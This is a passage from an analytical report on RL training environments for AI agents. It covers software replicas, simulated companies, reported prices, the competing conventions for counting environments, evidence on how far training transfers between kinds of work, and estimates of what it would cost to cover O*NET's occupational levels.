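Slack, Salesforce and Gmail are harder to copy than a food delivery site because they have more functions and many users who affect one another. They also vary in how closely they match O*NET. Salesforce is mainly for sales and customer service. Colleagues use Slack to send messages about any kind of work, so we learn almost nothing about which DWA a model practised from knowing that it trained in a Slack replica.

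Builders can combine these replicas when a problem needs more than one. Kourabi and Patel describe a programming problem that joins Slack, a browser and a code editor. Halfway through, the model receives a request on Slack to change a feature.

Turing's *Building Production-Ready RL Gyms for Commercial Agent Workflows Across 4 Platforms* describes a package that the data company built for a client. The package has replicas of LinkedIn Sales Navigator, HubSpot, Outreach and Calendly, and more than 100 problems about finding potential customers, contacting them and scheduling meetings with them. More than 50 of the problems require all four replicas.

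Each replica runs in its own container, and what the model does in one doesn't change the others. If it books a meeting in the Calendly replica, the meeting won't appear in the HubSpot replica. The grader inspects all four replicas at the end and uses a shared run number to connect the results. The package could therefore count as one environment for sales work, as four environments, or as more than 100.

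In O*NET, the package mainly covers sales representatives, and only some of their task statements. Turing's client therefore received four replicas for part of one occupation's work, whereas a single spreadsheet clone serves many occupations. Assigning one environment to each O*NET entry would count too few environments in the first case and too many in the second.

### A simulated company

The largest products simulate a whole business. Scale AI's Enterprise Atlas has four companies with more than 2,000 problems and 870,000 files and other items. One is a mobile game studio based on the records of a real company, from which Scale removed identifying details. It has 51 employees, ten software systems and a history from 2023 to 2026. The problems involve product management, engineering operations, marketing and finance. The other three are an accounting firm, a mortgage broker and a logistics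 company.

Each of these companies spans several occupations, and some occupations appear in more than one company. All four companies probably have work for an accountant, so the four environments would overlap in O*NET even though each would provide practice with completely different records.

*Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) describes Cirrus Sleep, an invented company that Turing built for testing and training models. The company sells sleep products directly to consumers and has more than 1,100 files from its first financial year, covering accounts, contracts, payroll, marketing, customer support and internal Slack messages. WOWO, an American radio station, summarizes a report in *The Atlantic* on similar simulations with performance reviews, workplace disputes and office gossip. Cirrus Sleep's employees have salaries and personal lives, and often suffer from burnout.

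The accountant's task of examining records for accuracy fits Cirrus Sleep almost exactly. The accounts agree with the bank statements, and the payroll agrees with the staff list. Online orders agree with recorded revenue only after a documented adjustment. Some other figures conflict by design, so the model has to decide which number to trust. A human resources specialist or a marketing manager could work from many of the same files.

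However, the records cover more occupations than the problems do. Finance and operations practitioners wrote all of the 500 or more problems, and the existing set covers accounting and financial planning. Turing is still developing problems on treasury work, due diligence for acquisitions, and technology planning. Counting every occupation that the records could support would give a much higher estimate of coverage than counting only those with a graded problem.

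The staff of Cirrus Sleep also exist only in the files supplied with each problem, so a model can read an employee's messages but can't ask the employee a question. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, says that when he asks people how much of their work involves other people, most say 60 or 70%. He estimates that about 1% of tests measure this. These figures are rough, but they suggest that even a company-sized environment can leave out much of what O*NET lists under negotiating, supervising and advising.

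Some products are organized around a project or a job instead of a company. Mercor has lawyers write a scenario from a real project and outline its emails and documents. The builders then load these into a clone of Google Workspace. WOWO describes a simulated lawsuit over a death in an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 documents. Either environment would cover the work of lawyers and perhaps paralegals, but only for one type of case.

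Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that the startup Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs, such as accounting or healthcare administration. Its products come closest to matching an O*NET entry, but that entry is an occupation, not one of the four levels of activity. One environment per occupation would give 923 environments.

### Prices and purchases

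Most published prices come from interviews or from sellers, and they vary a lot.

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality replica of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain, from one interviewee |
| One training problem, early 2026 | Mostly $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain, from several interviewees |
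| One training problem, later in 2026 | $50 to $10,000; $2,000 in an example from law | Mercor's chief executive, in Sequoia Capital's transcript |

Mercor's higher prices partly reflect the cost of experts. In Foody's example, a problem that takes ten hours to write at $150 an hour costs $1,500 before Mercor adds its margin. An environment or problem also costs four to five times as much if the seller can't offer it to other laboratories, according to two founders who spoke to Barber and Denain.

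Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website clones to develop and train ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 clones would cost $6 million. That is small next to the $1 billion or more that Anthropic discussed spending on environments over one year, according to The Information, cited by Barber and Denain.

Foody says some leading laboratories might buy 50,000 problems a month from Mercor. At $2,000 per problem, one such laboratory would spend $1.2 billion a year, over half of the $2 billion annual revenue rate that Foody's interviewer attributes to Mercor. So either very few laboratories buy this many or the average price is well below $2,000.

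Other signs point to rapid growth. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that annualized revenue at Fleet, which sells replicas of software such as Salesforce and Excel, grew from $1 million in 2025 to $60 million in April 2026. Fleet calculates the figure by multiplying its latest quarter by four, so one unusually good quarter could inflate it. Constantin (2026) reports in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* that the training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in 12 months on company data for training agents. If it does, simulated companies built from real records may become much more common.

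### Whether laboratories pay for settings or problems

Chakra Labs, which sells training problems, claims that labs "aren't buying environments—they're buying tasks". It compares an environment to a book of practice exams, which a student buys for the questions. By this argument, a DoorDash replica without realistic data and good problems is worth nothing to a lab. Foody likewise says customers most often pay per problem.

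Weichsel takes almost the opposite view of Cirrus Sleep and writes that "the expensive artifact is not any single task, it's the company". Chakra Labs, Mercor and Turing all have a commercial interest in the answer, because the first two sell problems and Turing is promoting a platform for building companies.

The reported prices suggest that whether the problems or the replicated software costs more depends on the product. A set of 300 problems at $200 to $2,000 each would cost $60,000 to $600,000. That is three to 30 times the price of a $20,000 website clone, but between a fifth and twice the price of a $300,000 replica of Slack. This comparison is rough because sellers often deliver the problems and software together, and the quoted prices may not fully separate the two.

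Reuse makes the problems more important over time. According to Kourabi and Patel, a laboratory buys a website clone once and can train later models on it, but has to keep replacing the problems. Chakra Labs's claim is therefore probably right for simple websites, but less convincing for complex products and simulated companies.

### Two ways to count environments

The same disagreement affects what people mean by the number of environments. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggested that the number of useful environments was limiting how much AI companies could scale up reinforcement learning. A reader of the post asked online whether this meant the number of types, such as one for coding and one for mathematics, or the number of copies a company could run.

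The author was counting distinct problems with graders, rather than either of these. By that count, each SWE-bench problem would be a separate environment, even though they all have the same basic setup. The author added that the problems also have to differ enough to be useful. OpenAI could easily generate more grade-school mathematics problems, but another one would be worthless for training.

The other convention counts simulated settings, however many problems each one holds. The two give very different totals for the same product.

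| Product | Simulated settings | Graded problems | Problems per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 12 repositories | 2,294 | 191 |
| Turing's sales package | 4 product replicas | Over 100 | About 25 |
| Enterprise Atlas | 4 companies | Over 2,000 | About 500 |
| Cirrus Sleep | 1 company | Over 500 | About 500 |

The figures for SWE-bench come from Epoch AI, which also counts 2,290 container images for it, so counting containers would give almost the same total as counting problems. The same could be true of Cirrus Sleep, because Turing delivers each problem as a self-contained package with its own input files.

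Mercor's products show that even a count of settings can be ambiguous. Foody divides an environment into apps (the software clones), worlds (the documents and messages inside them) and tasks. If Mercor replaced the law firm's documents in its Google Workspace clone with a bank's, the available actions and the software's responses would stay the same. Under the definition in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, the two versions could therefore still be one environment with different starting states. A seller could reasonably call them two, since experts would have to create a new set of records.

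### Counts in model reports

Published reports on models use both conventions, sometimes together. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports more than 1,800 distinct environments and 85,000 prompts. The ratio of about 47 prompts per environment is probably misleading, because DeepSeek seems to have generated the environments for general tool use, while the prompts presumably include other work, such as the 24,667 coding problems from GitHub that Kourabi and Patel mention. If each coding problem has its own copy of a repository and every copy counts as an environment, DeepSeek had over 26,000 environments.

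A later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), defines a training problem as a combination of a problem, an environment and a system for verifying the result. The environment is therefore one part of each problem, so the natural count is one environment per problem. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, describes methods that start with an existing problem and build an interactive environment around it, which can encourage the same way of counting.

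The survey also mentions AgentScaler, a research system that builds environments from 30,000 APIs (interfaces that let one program use another). One environment can include many APIs, so 30,000 is not a count of environments.

The number of copies running at once also differs from the number of environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that generated 1,000 environments with databases, for uses such as shopping, travel and finance. Each training step used 1,024 running instances. Kourabi and Patel say that the developers of the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 instances at once. These instance counts measure computing infrastructure, and all the instances could in principle be copies of one environment.

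DeepSeek's 1,800 environments are close in number to O*NET's 2,087 DWAs, but this is probably a coincidence, since generated settings for tool use needn't correspond to DWAs. DeepSeek's 85,000 prompts are 4.5 times the number of O*NET task statements, which is 18,838. A laboratory that bought 50,000 problems a month would have more problems than that in less than two weeks. If "environment" means a graded problem, a laboratory can have more environments than O*NET has task statements, its finest level, and still have none for most occupations.

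## How far training carries over from one environment to another

A laboratory could have no environment for most occupations and still produce a model that does their work well, if practice with ledgers and code repositories also made the model better at underwriting loans or planning hospital shifts. Researchers have to measure this transfer by training a model on some work and testing it on other work, because coverage can't show whether it happens.

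### A criterion for the unit

Several O*NET entries belong in one environment if training on some of them improves a model's performance on the rest about as much as training on the rest directly would. For example, the detailed work activity (DWA) "Examine financial records" covers 23 task statements, including some for accountants, revenue agents and fundraisers. If training on the accountants' tasks made a model nearly as good at the revenue agents' and fundraisers' tasks as training on those tasks directly would, one environment would be enough for the whole DWA. If it improved the model only on the accountants' tasks, the DWA would be too broad for one environment.

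The transfer ratio puts a number on "about as much". For two kinds of work, A and B, it is

T(A→B) = (gain on B from training on A) / (gain on B from training on B)

Suppose a model solves 30% of the problems in B. After training on A it solves 50%, and after the same amount of training on B instead it solves 70%. The gains are 20 and 40 points, so the ratio of the first to the second is 0.5. At a ratio of 1, training on A improves the model at B as much as training on B does. At 0 it has no effect on B, and below 0 it makes the model worse at B.

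Here is an invented example with four DWAs. Each row is a separate training run from the same starting model, and the figures are gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Examining accounts | Verifying loan files | Booking appointments | Planning staff shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examining accounts | 40 | 27 | 3 | 4 |
| Verifying loan files | 34 | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| Booking appointments | 2 | 3 | 20 | 21 |
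| Planning staff shifts | 4 | 0 | 17 | 25 |

Training on accounts raises the score for loan files by 27 points, against 30 from direct training, so the ratio is 0.90. Training on loan files raises the score for accounts by 34 points, against 40 from direct training, a ratio of 0.85. The two scheduling activities have ratios of 0.84 and 0.85. No ratio between a financial activity and a scheduling activity exceeds 0.16. If an estimator accepts a ratio of 0.8 in both directions, the four DWAs count as two units. With a minimum of 0.9, they count as four, so the count still depends on the estimator's judgment about how much loss to accept.

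Transfer can also work in only one direction. If training on auditing helped a model verify loan files, but training on loan verification barely improved its auditing, a developer could build only the auditing environment. A chain of similar activities can also connect two that have almost nothing in common, so an estimator has to check every pair of activities in a proposed unit, not just adjacent ones.

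### Ratios from five small environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the scores needed to calculate these ratios in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, but don't calculate them. They trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in one of five environments at a time, then tested each trained model in all five. The environments are WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, where the model answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts items from the game Minecraft; ALFWorld, where it does household chores described in text; and BabyAI, a simple grid world.

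The table shows the transfer ratios for the larger model. Each row is a training environment, and each column is a test environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| SearchQA | 0.32 | 1 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.61 |
| TextCraft | 0.17 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ALFWorld | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.27 |
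| BabyAI | −0.32 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1 |

The median of the 20 ratios between different environments is about 0.09, and five are negative. The three highest are all for tests in BabyAI. The untrained model already scored 67% there and direct training added only 22 points, so even a modest gain from training in another environment produces a high ratio.

Training the 7B model directly on TextCraft raised its score there by 47 points, while training it in any other environment raised that score by between 1.6 and 7.1 points. Xi and colleagues describe TextCraft as an environment to which models generalize well because all of these gains were positive. The ratio is worth calculating because it also accounts for their size relative to the gain from direct training.

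Outside the BabyAI column, the highest transfer ratio is 0.32, from SearchQA to WebShop. Both involve searching, and the trained model had learned to search for the key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search bar. The worst case is from BabyAI to WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model came to rely on the list. But the smaller model gained 13 points on WebShop after training in BabyAI, a ratio of 0.18. So the transfer ratio between two kinds of work can be positive for one model and negative for another.

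Training carries over far more within a single environment than between environments. Xi and colleagues also divided each environment's problems into easy and hard ones. When the 7B model trained only on easy problems, its gain on the hard ones was 64% to 94% of its gain from training on hard ones. In WebShop, it gained 60 points on hard problems after training on easy ones and 64 after training on hard ones.

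In O*NET's terms, the easy and hard problems are the same activity with new data. Moving between environments changes both the activity and the software, so we can't tell from these results which change blocks the transfer. Three of the five settings are games or household simulations that resemble few jobs, and both models are very small by 2026 standards.

### One simulated shop and four outside tests

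A much larger model did better after training in a setting closer to real work. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion parameters, in one environment that simulates customer support at an invented retailer of computer parts. The environment has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and so on. The model went once through 1,000 training problems, making 16 attempts at each.

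| Test | Before | After | Difference from the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 held-out CoreCraft problems | 25.4% | 36.8% | Same activity and software, new problems |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | Customer service in another shop's system |
| BFCL Parallel | 91.0% | 95.5% | Several calls to software tools at once |
| BFCL Simple | 91.5% | 93.5% | Single calls to software tools |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | Mostly other activities, in 32 applications |

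Toolathlon is the most interesting of these because its problems include managing servers and grading students' assignments. After training, the model solved about seven more of the 108 problems per run. It also became more consistent, solving 19 problems in all three runs, up from 10.

The outside gains can't be converted into transfer ratios because Mehta and colleagues didn't train a second model directly on the outside work. On Toolathlon, the ratio would be about 0.7 if direct training added 10 points, but 0.2 if it added 34. They also didn't test simpler versions of the environment, so their view that realism and expert-written rubrics caused the transfer is a guess. They work for Surge AI, which sells environments, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

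The model may have learned some general work habits. On Toolathlon it took an average of 33 turns per problem after training, up from 28, apparently because it checked more. In one CoreCraft problem, the model has to find all of a product's orders in November, and the search tool returns at most ten at a time. GPT-5.2 treated the first ten as the complete list. A model that learns to request the next page in a shop's order system would probably do the same in a hospital's system, but it wouldn't have learned the hospital's rules for discharging patients. A second environment that taught the same habit would presumably add less than the first.

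### Whether training on code is enough

Programming problems are plentiful and easy to grade, so they would be a convenient way to train models for office work if the skills carried over. Two Chinese developers report different results on whether they do.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes an experiment with 1,827 environments that DeepSeek generated, containing 4,417 training problems, or about 2.4 each. In one problem, the model must plan a three-day trip without repeating a hotel or restaurant, under spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. DeepSeek trained a model by reinforcement learning on these problems alone, then tested it on customer service and on tools such as databases and browsers, in settings that weren't part of the training. It reports substantial improvements on all three tests (Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe).

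An earlier DeepSeek model, whose reinforcement learning used only code and search environments, did not improve on the same tests. This suggests that extensive training in two areas can fail to improve other tool use. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two models may have differed in more than their environments.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) instead claims that reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 code problems carries over to mathematics, general reasoning and other agentic work. Xiaomi's environments also included terminal operations, web development and general tool use. If some of those contributed to the transfer, Xiaomi's result conflicts less with DeepSeek's. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) claims transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to programming.

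Training on mathematics seems to carry over less than training on code. The founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics problems are easy to make but training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities.

### More environments or more problems

If training in one environment carried over completely to the others in some broad category, adding environments in that category would help a model no more than adding problems to one of them. Several experiments have compared the two.

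Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of how far training carries over in *RLVE*. They wrote 400 programs that each generate one kind of reasoning puzzle, such as sorting a list of numbers or solving a Sudoku, and grade the answer. They call each program an environment, although the model has nothing to act on, so it is closer to a family of training problems than to a simulated setting. They trained four small models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 programs under an identical setup, then tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other programs. Every model did better with each larger set. Since one program can generate unlimited problems, the models trained on a single program were limited by the variety of problems rather than the number.

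*DIVE* (2026) finds the same with software tools. One experiment kept the number of training examples at 12,000 and increased the number of areas the tools covered from one to four. Another kept the same search and browsing tools and increased the examples from 12,000 to 48,000. Adding variety gave larger gains on unfamiliar tools, while adding examples mainly improved routines the model had already practised. The benefit of variety appeared when the model learned by imitating examples and grew when reinforcement learning followed.

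Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, with 849 trained models of four sizes and 458,752 generated problems. They separately varied the tools, the databases behind the tools, and the problems. They found that, as the budget grows, adding new tools and databases helps more than adding problems. This favours counting by setting, at least for generated environments, because an environment consists mostly of its tools and databases.

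Other researchers have looked for the point at which another environment stops helping much:

- *Agent-World* (2026) goes from no training environments to 1,978. The average score on four tests rises from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller improvements after the first 500 environments. One web search test, which rises from 7% to 47%, accounts for about half of the average gain.
- *ToolVerse* (2026) goes from 100 environments to 422, and the score on a version of BFCL rises from 35.0% to 37.5%. That is 322 more environments for 2.5 points.
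- *EnvFactory* (2026) compares 50, 75 and 85 environments on the same test and reports diminishing returns, because the step to 75 helped more than the step to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so a larger gain from the first is what we would expect anyway.

Training on more environments can make a model perform worse. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) reports that, for models that work with images, success on problems like those in training peaks at 66.3% with 40 environments and falls to 42.1% with 160. Each environment contributed 256 training samples in both cases, so the larger set had four times as much data. A selected set of environments did better than the full set on every test with less than a fifth of the data. Environments can evidently interfere with each other, and a transfer ratio for two environments at a time wouldn't show this.

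### How the tests relate to O*NET's levels

None of these experiments used O*NET's levels to choose what to train on and what to hold out, so the comparison below is a rough interpretation of their tests.

| Experiment | Same activity, new data | Same activity, other software | Another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, 7B model | Ratios of 0.64 to 0.94, from easy to hard problems | Not tested | Ratios of −0.32 to 0.61, with other software too |
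| Mehta and colleagues | +11.4 points | +7.4 points (τ²-Bench Retail) | +6.8 points (Toolathlon), with other software too |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, generated environments | Not tested | Possibly some overlap | Substantial gains, with other software too |
| Zeng and colleagues | Not reported by number of environments | Not applicable | Gains that grow with the number of puzzle types |

The middle column has the least evidence, but it matters a lot to an estimator because occupations that share a DWA or an intermediate work activity (IWA) often use different software. The only clear result in that column is for transfer from computer parts to another shop, and most people would describe those two jobs in the same words.

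*WorkGenesis* (2026) comes closest to an experiment based on O*NET. It uses O*NET's descriptions of occupations to turn fragments of real records into training problems, then tests the resulting model, Fx-Work-35B, on GDPval and two other sets of professional work. This shows that O*NET can help build environments, but not how far apart two O*NET entries can be before training on one stops helping with the other. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends O*NET as a guide to coverage and leaves comparisons of transfer to future work.

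### The case that transfer is broad

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, give the most ambitious version of this view. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually trained a separate model for each language task. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. Barnett and colleagues expect the same change in reinforcement learning once developers train models across thousands of diverse environments. They estimate that the training tasks would need to add up to about 10,000 years of human work. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, was trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems, which they estimate would take a person about six years at five minutes each.

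Their main evidence is the analogy, and they admit that reinforcement learning in 2025 generalized poorly. They also run Mechanize, a company that builds environments. But later experiments support part of the prediction. In *RLVE* and *Agent-World*, performance on unseen tests rose with the number of environments, and DeepSeek's model improved at using tools it hadn't trained with. Supporters can also cite CoreCraft, where training in a single environment about computer parts improved a large model at work as different as grading coursework.

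Even on this view, practice in one field doesn't teach a model everything. Barnett and colleagues want models to practise by rebuilding existing software, which is easy to grade by checking whether the copy behaves like the original. They doubt this would teach a model high-level management.

### The case that gains stay near the trained work

People who expect each job to need its own treatment can cite the low ratios from Xi and colleagues and the failure of code and search practice to carry over in DeepSeek's comparison. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found a worse result in its preliminary experiments, where scores in unseen environments fell while scores in the trained ones rose.

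*CrossEnv* (2026) has a milder example. Training on problems that require several environments at once gave better results than training on problems confined to one. The trained model also beat the original on two outside tests, but only matched it on τ²-bench.

Developers could still train one model for many jobs even if transfer is narrow. Xi and colleagues trained their 7B model in WebShop and then in TextCraft. It reached 82.5% in TextCraft, slightly above the model trained only there, and its WebShop score barely changed. A laboratory could add occupations this way without losing performance on the earlier ones, but it would have to build something to train on for each.

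### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the evidence on the two sides is compatible, because the experiments measure different things. Studies that report broad transfer usually test whether a model improves at all on an unseen test, whereas a transfer ratio compares that improvement with what direct training would have achieved. A seven-point gain on Toolathlon is real progress for a developer who had no plans to train on that work, but it might be a small part of the gain from direct training.

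The scaling results also have two possible explanations. Training on more environments may teach a model something more general, so that it does better at new work however different that work is from its training. Or the work in the test may be closer to the training, because a set of 1,978 environments is more likely to include one that resembles it. *Agent-World* attributes its early gains to better coverage of important patterns of interaction, which sounds like the second explanation. If the first is right, a developer would need far fewer environments to cover the economy.

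The choice of tests probably also makes transfer look broader than it is. BFCL, τ²-bench and Toolathlon all reward a model for calling tools correctly and keeping track of several steps, which it can practise in almost any environment with tools. They hardly measure an auditor's judgment about whether an explanation is plausible, which draws on knowledge that a customer-support environment doesn't contain.

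*From Pixels to Digital Agents* proposes that transfer depends on shared mental demands, not the field of application. It compares the abilities required in more than 300 environments and finds, for instance, that healthcare and web navigation both depend heavily on deduction. If this were right, broad units would make sense even across very different occupations. But the comparison shows only that the environments make similar demands, because it didn't involve training a model on web navigation and testing it on healthcare.

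An experiment designed around O*NET could settle more of this than adding more environments. A full set of ratios would need one training run per entry, or 41 runs for the generalized work activities (GWAs), 332 for the IWAs and 2,087 for the DWAs. A sample would need far fewer. Researchers could pick five IWAs with four DWAs in each, train one model per DWA, and test all 20 models on all 20 DWAs. That would give 60 ratios between DWAs in the same IWA and 320 between DWAs in different ones. If the ratios averaged 0.9 within IWAs and 0.1 between them, the IWA would be a good unit for that work. If both averages were near 0.1, even the IWA would be too broad. The researchers would also need to test each DWA in software that the model hadn't trained with, or they might mistake familiarity with one accounting program for skill at accounting.

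## How the estimated count and cost change with the level

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many training environments each O*NET level would require. The totals below are original calculations from O*NET's counts and reported prices, so they depend heavily on a few assumptions.

### The formula for the count

The number of environments is a product of three factors:

environments = units at the level × share that software can simulate × environments per unit

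The simplest estimate sets the last two factors to 1, as if software could simulate everything and each O*NET entry needed exactly one environment.

| Level | Environments | Multiple of the GWA count | Environments per unit if the economy really needs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task statements | 18,838 | 459 | 0.11 |
| Detailed work activities (DWAs) | 2,087 | 51 | 0.96 |
| Intermediate work activities (IWAs) | 332 | 8 | 6.0 |
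| Generalized work activities (GWAs) | 41 | 1 | 49 |

The last column assumes a total of 2,000 environments, a number invented to show where the 459-fold range comes from. The economy's work is the same whichever list describes it, so the number of environments it needs can't depend on the list. With a total of 2,000, a correct estimate would use 0.11 environments per task statement or 49 per GWA. The range appears only because the simple estimate uses 1 environment per item at every level, which can be right for at most one level.

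The third factor is hard to measure, but examples from earlier sections suggest how much it varies. One simulated office could serve most of three financial DWAs, which is about 0.33 environments per DWA. "Analyze business or financial data" might need that office and four other settings. GDPval's single software setup touches 26 GWAs, which is about 0.04 environments per GWA.

### How far the filters move the count

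The second factor removes work that software can't simulate. Applying the filters that researchers have used on task statements gives these counts:

| Filter | Environments at one per statement | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,838 | |
| Physical gate | 10,045 | 1.9-fold |
| Computer use | 5,806 | 3.2-fold |
| Feasibility index above 56.9 | About 4,500 | 4.2-fold |
| Shao and colleagues' four filters | 2,131 | 8.8-fold |

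At the broader levels, an estimator also has to decide how to count units that mix digital and physical work. The physical gate passes 56% of the statements it scores. If every DWA had nine statements, with digital and physical ones distributed at random, keeping every DWA with at least one digital statement would keep 99.9% of them, while keeping only the purely digital DWAs would leave about 11. If no DWA contained both kinds of statement, either rule would leave about 1,170. Real DWAs fall between these two cases, since most are mainly digital or mainly physical but some are mixed.

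A GWA has about 460 statements on average, so nearly all 41 would keep at least one digital statement under any of these filters. Filtering therefore shrinks the gap between the levels. There are 459 times as many task statements as GWAs without a filter, about 245 times as many after the physical gate, and about 52 times as many after Shao and colleagues' filters. Even with the strictest filter, the choice of level adds more uncertainty than the choice of filter.

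### The cost of covering every unit

If each unit needs one website clone at $20,000 and 100 training problems at $1,000 each, it would cost $120,000. If it instead needs a replica of a complex product at $300,000 and 300 problems at $2,000 each, it would cost $900,000. The prices for the clone, the replica and the problems all fall within the ranges that environment companies and their customers have reported.

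| Level | At $120,000 per unit | At $900,000 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements | $2.26 billion | $17.0 billion |
| DWAs | $250 million | $1.88 billion |
| IWAs | $40 million | $299 million |
| GWAs | $4.9 million | $37 million |

Covering all the DWAs at the higher price costs $1.88 billion, a little less than covering all the task statements, the level below, at the lower price. A reader who sees only a total of around $2 billion can't tell which level and price the estimator used.

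To see which inputs matter most, take the DWA estimate of $250 million and change one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Total cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | GWA to task statement | $4.9 million to $2.26 billion | 459 |
| Environments per unit | 0.33 to 5 | $83 million to $1.25 billion | 15 |
| Problems per environment | 25 to 500 | $94 million to $1.09 billion | 12 |
| Price per problem | $200 to $2,000 | $83 million to $459 million | 5.5 |
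| Price of the software | $20,000 to $300,000 | $250 million to $835 million | 3.3 |
| Share that software can simulate | 0.56 to 1 | $140 million to $250 million | 1.8 |

The price of the software has a fairly small effect on the total because problems account for $100,000 of the $120,000. Finding out how many problems each environment needs would therefore improve the estimate more than finding out what a good replica costs.

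These are also one-time costs, and replacing problems that the model has learned to solve would add more each year.

### What laboratories have budgeted

Anthropic discussed spending $1 billion or more on environments over a year, according to reports in September 2025. At $120,000 per unit, $1 billion would pay for about 8,300 units, enough to cover 44% of the task statements or to build four units for every DWA. At $900,000 per unit, it would pay for about 1,100 units, enough to cover 6% of the task statements or 53% of the DWAs.

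Anthropic may have spent much less at first. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an article from an investment firm, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments from vendors. Wing VC expected laboratories' total spending on environments to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic had been spending $90 million, fivefold growth would bring that to only $450 million. The estimate probably excludes environments that Anthropic builds itself, which might explain some of the difference.

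Other reported figures combine environments with other kinds of training data:

- The news outlet ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments together in 2025, rising to $8 billion in 2030.
- Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models.
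- The six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes report summarized in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

Mercor's revenue figure is useful because it comes from financial documents instead of plans. It is another reason to doubt that laboratories often buy 50,000 problems a month at $2,000 each, since six months of purchases at that rate would cost $600 million, nearly all of Mercor's revenue for the half-year.

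A laboratory could probably afford the lower-priced estimate for every task statement, $2.26 billion. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. At that rate, the lower-priced estimate would equal about 19% of a year's spending on those purposes, while the higher-priced estimate of $17 billion would exceed a full year's spending. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

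In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) suggested that AI companies might reasonably devote 5% of their total spending to environments. He estimated 2025 spending at perhaps $30 billion for OpenAI and about $6 billion for Anthropic, which would give environment budgets of $1.5 billion and $300 million. He calculated that $1 billion buys 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000.

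He uses "environment" to mean roughly one graded problem. A million problems would be about 53 per task statement, 480 per DWA, 3,000 per IWA or 24,000 per GWA. So $1 billion could buy some training problems for every O*NET entry at any level, as long as the software around them was cheap and each problem cost no more than about $1,000.

Greenblatt also tentatively guesses that human engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment. At three days each, making one environment per task statement would take about 226 engineer-years, compared with 25 for one per DWA, four for one per IWA and half a year for one per GWA. He probably had programming environments in mind, which are quick to set up, so these figures are likely too low for environments that involve accounting systems or hospital records.

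### The assumption about problems per unit

The cost tables use the same number of problems for every unit, however much work the unit contains. At 100 problems per unit, the estimate is 1,883,800 problems by task statement and 4,100 by GWA. Most of the saving at the GWA level therefore comes from training on 99.8% fewer problems, and very little from needing less software.

A collection of 4,100 problems would be tiny for a whole economy. DeepSeek used 4,417 in a single experiment, and GDPval has 1,320 for only 44 occupations.

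The alternative is to fix the total number of problems and use the level only to decide how many pieces of software to build. The cost is then

cost = (units × price of software) + (total problems × price per problem)

At every level, the 1.88 million problems cost $1,000 each, or $1.88 billion in total. The software adds $377 million at the task-statement level and less than $1 million at the GWA level.

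Either assumption is extreme. With 100 problems per unit, a GWA needs no more practice than a single task statement. With a fixed total, a GWA with 460 statements needs 460 times as much practice as one of them, so training on one statement saves nothing on the others. A general version lets the number of problems grow with the size of the unit:

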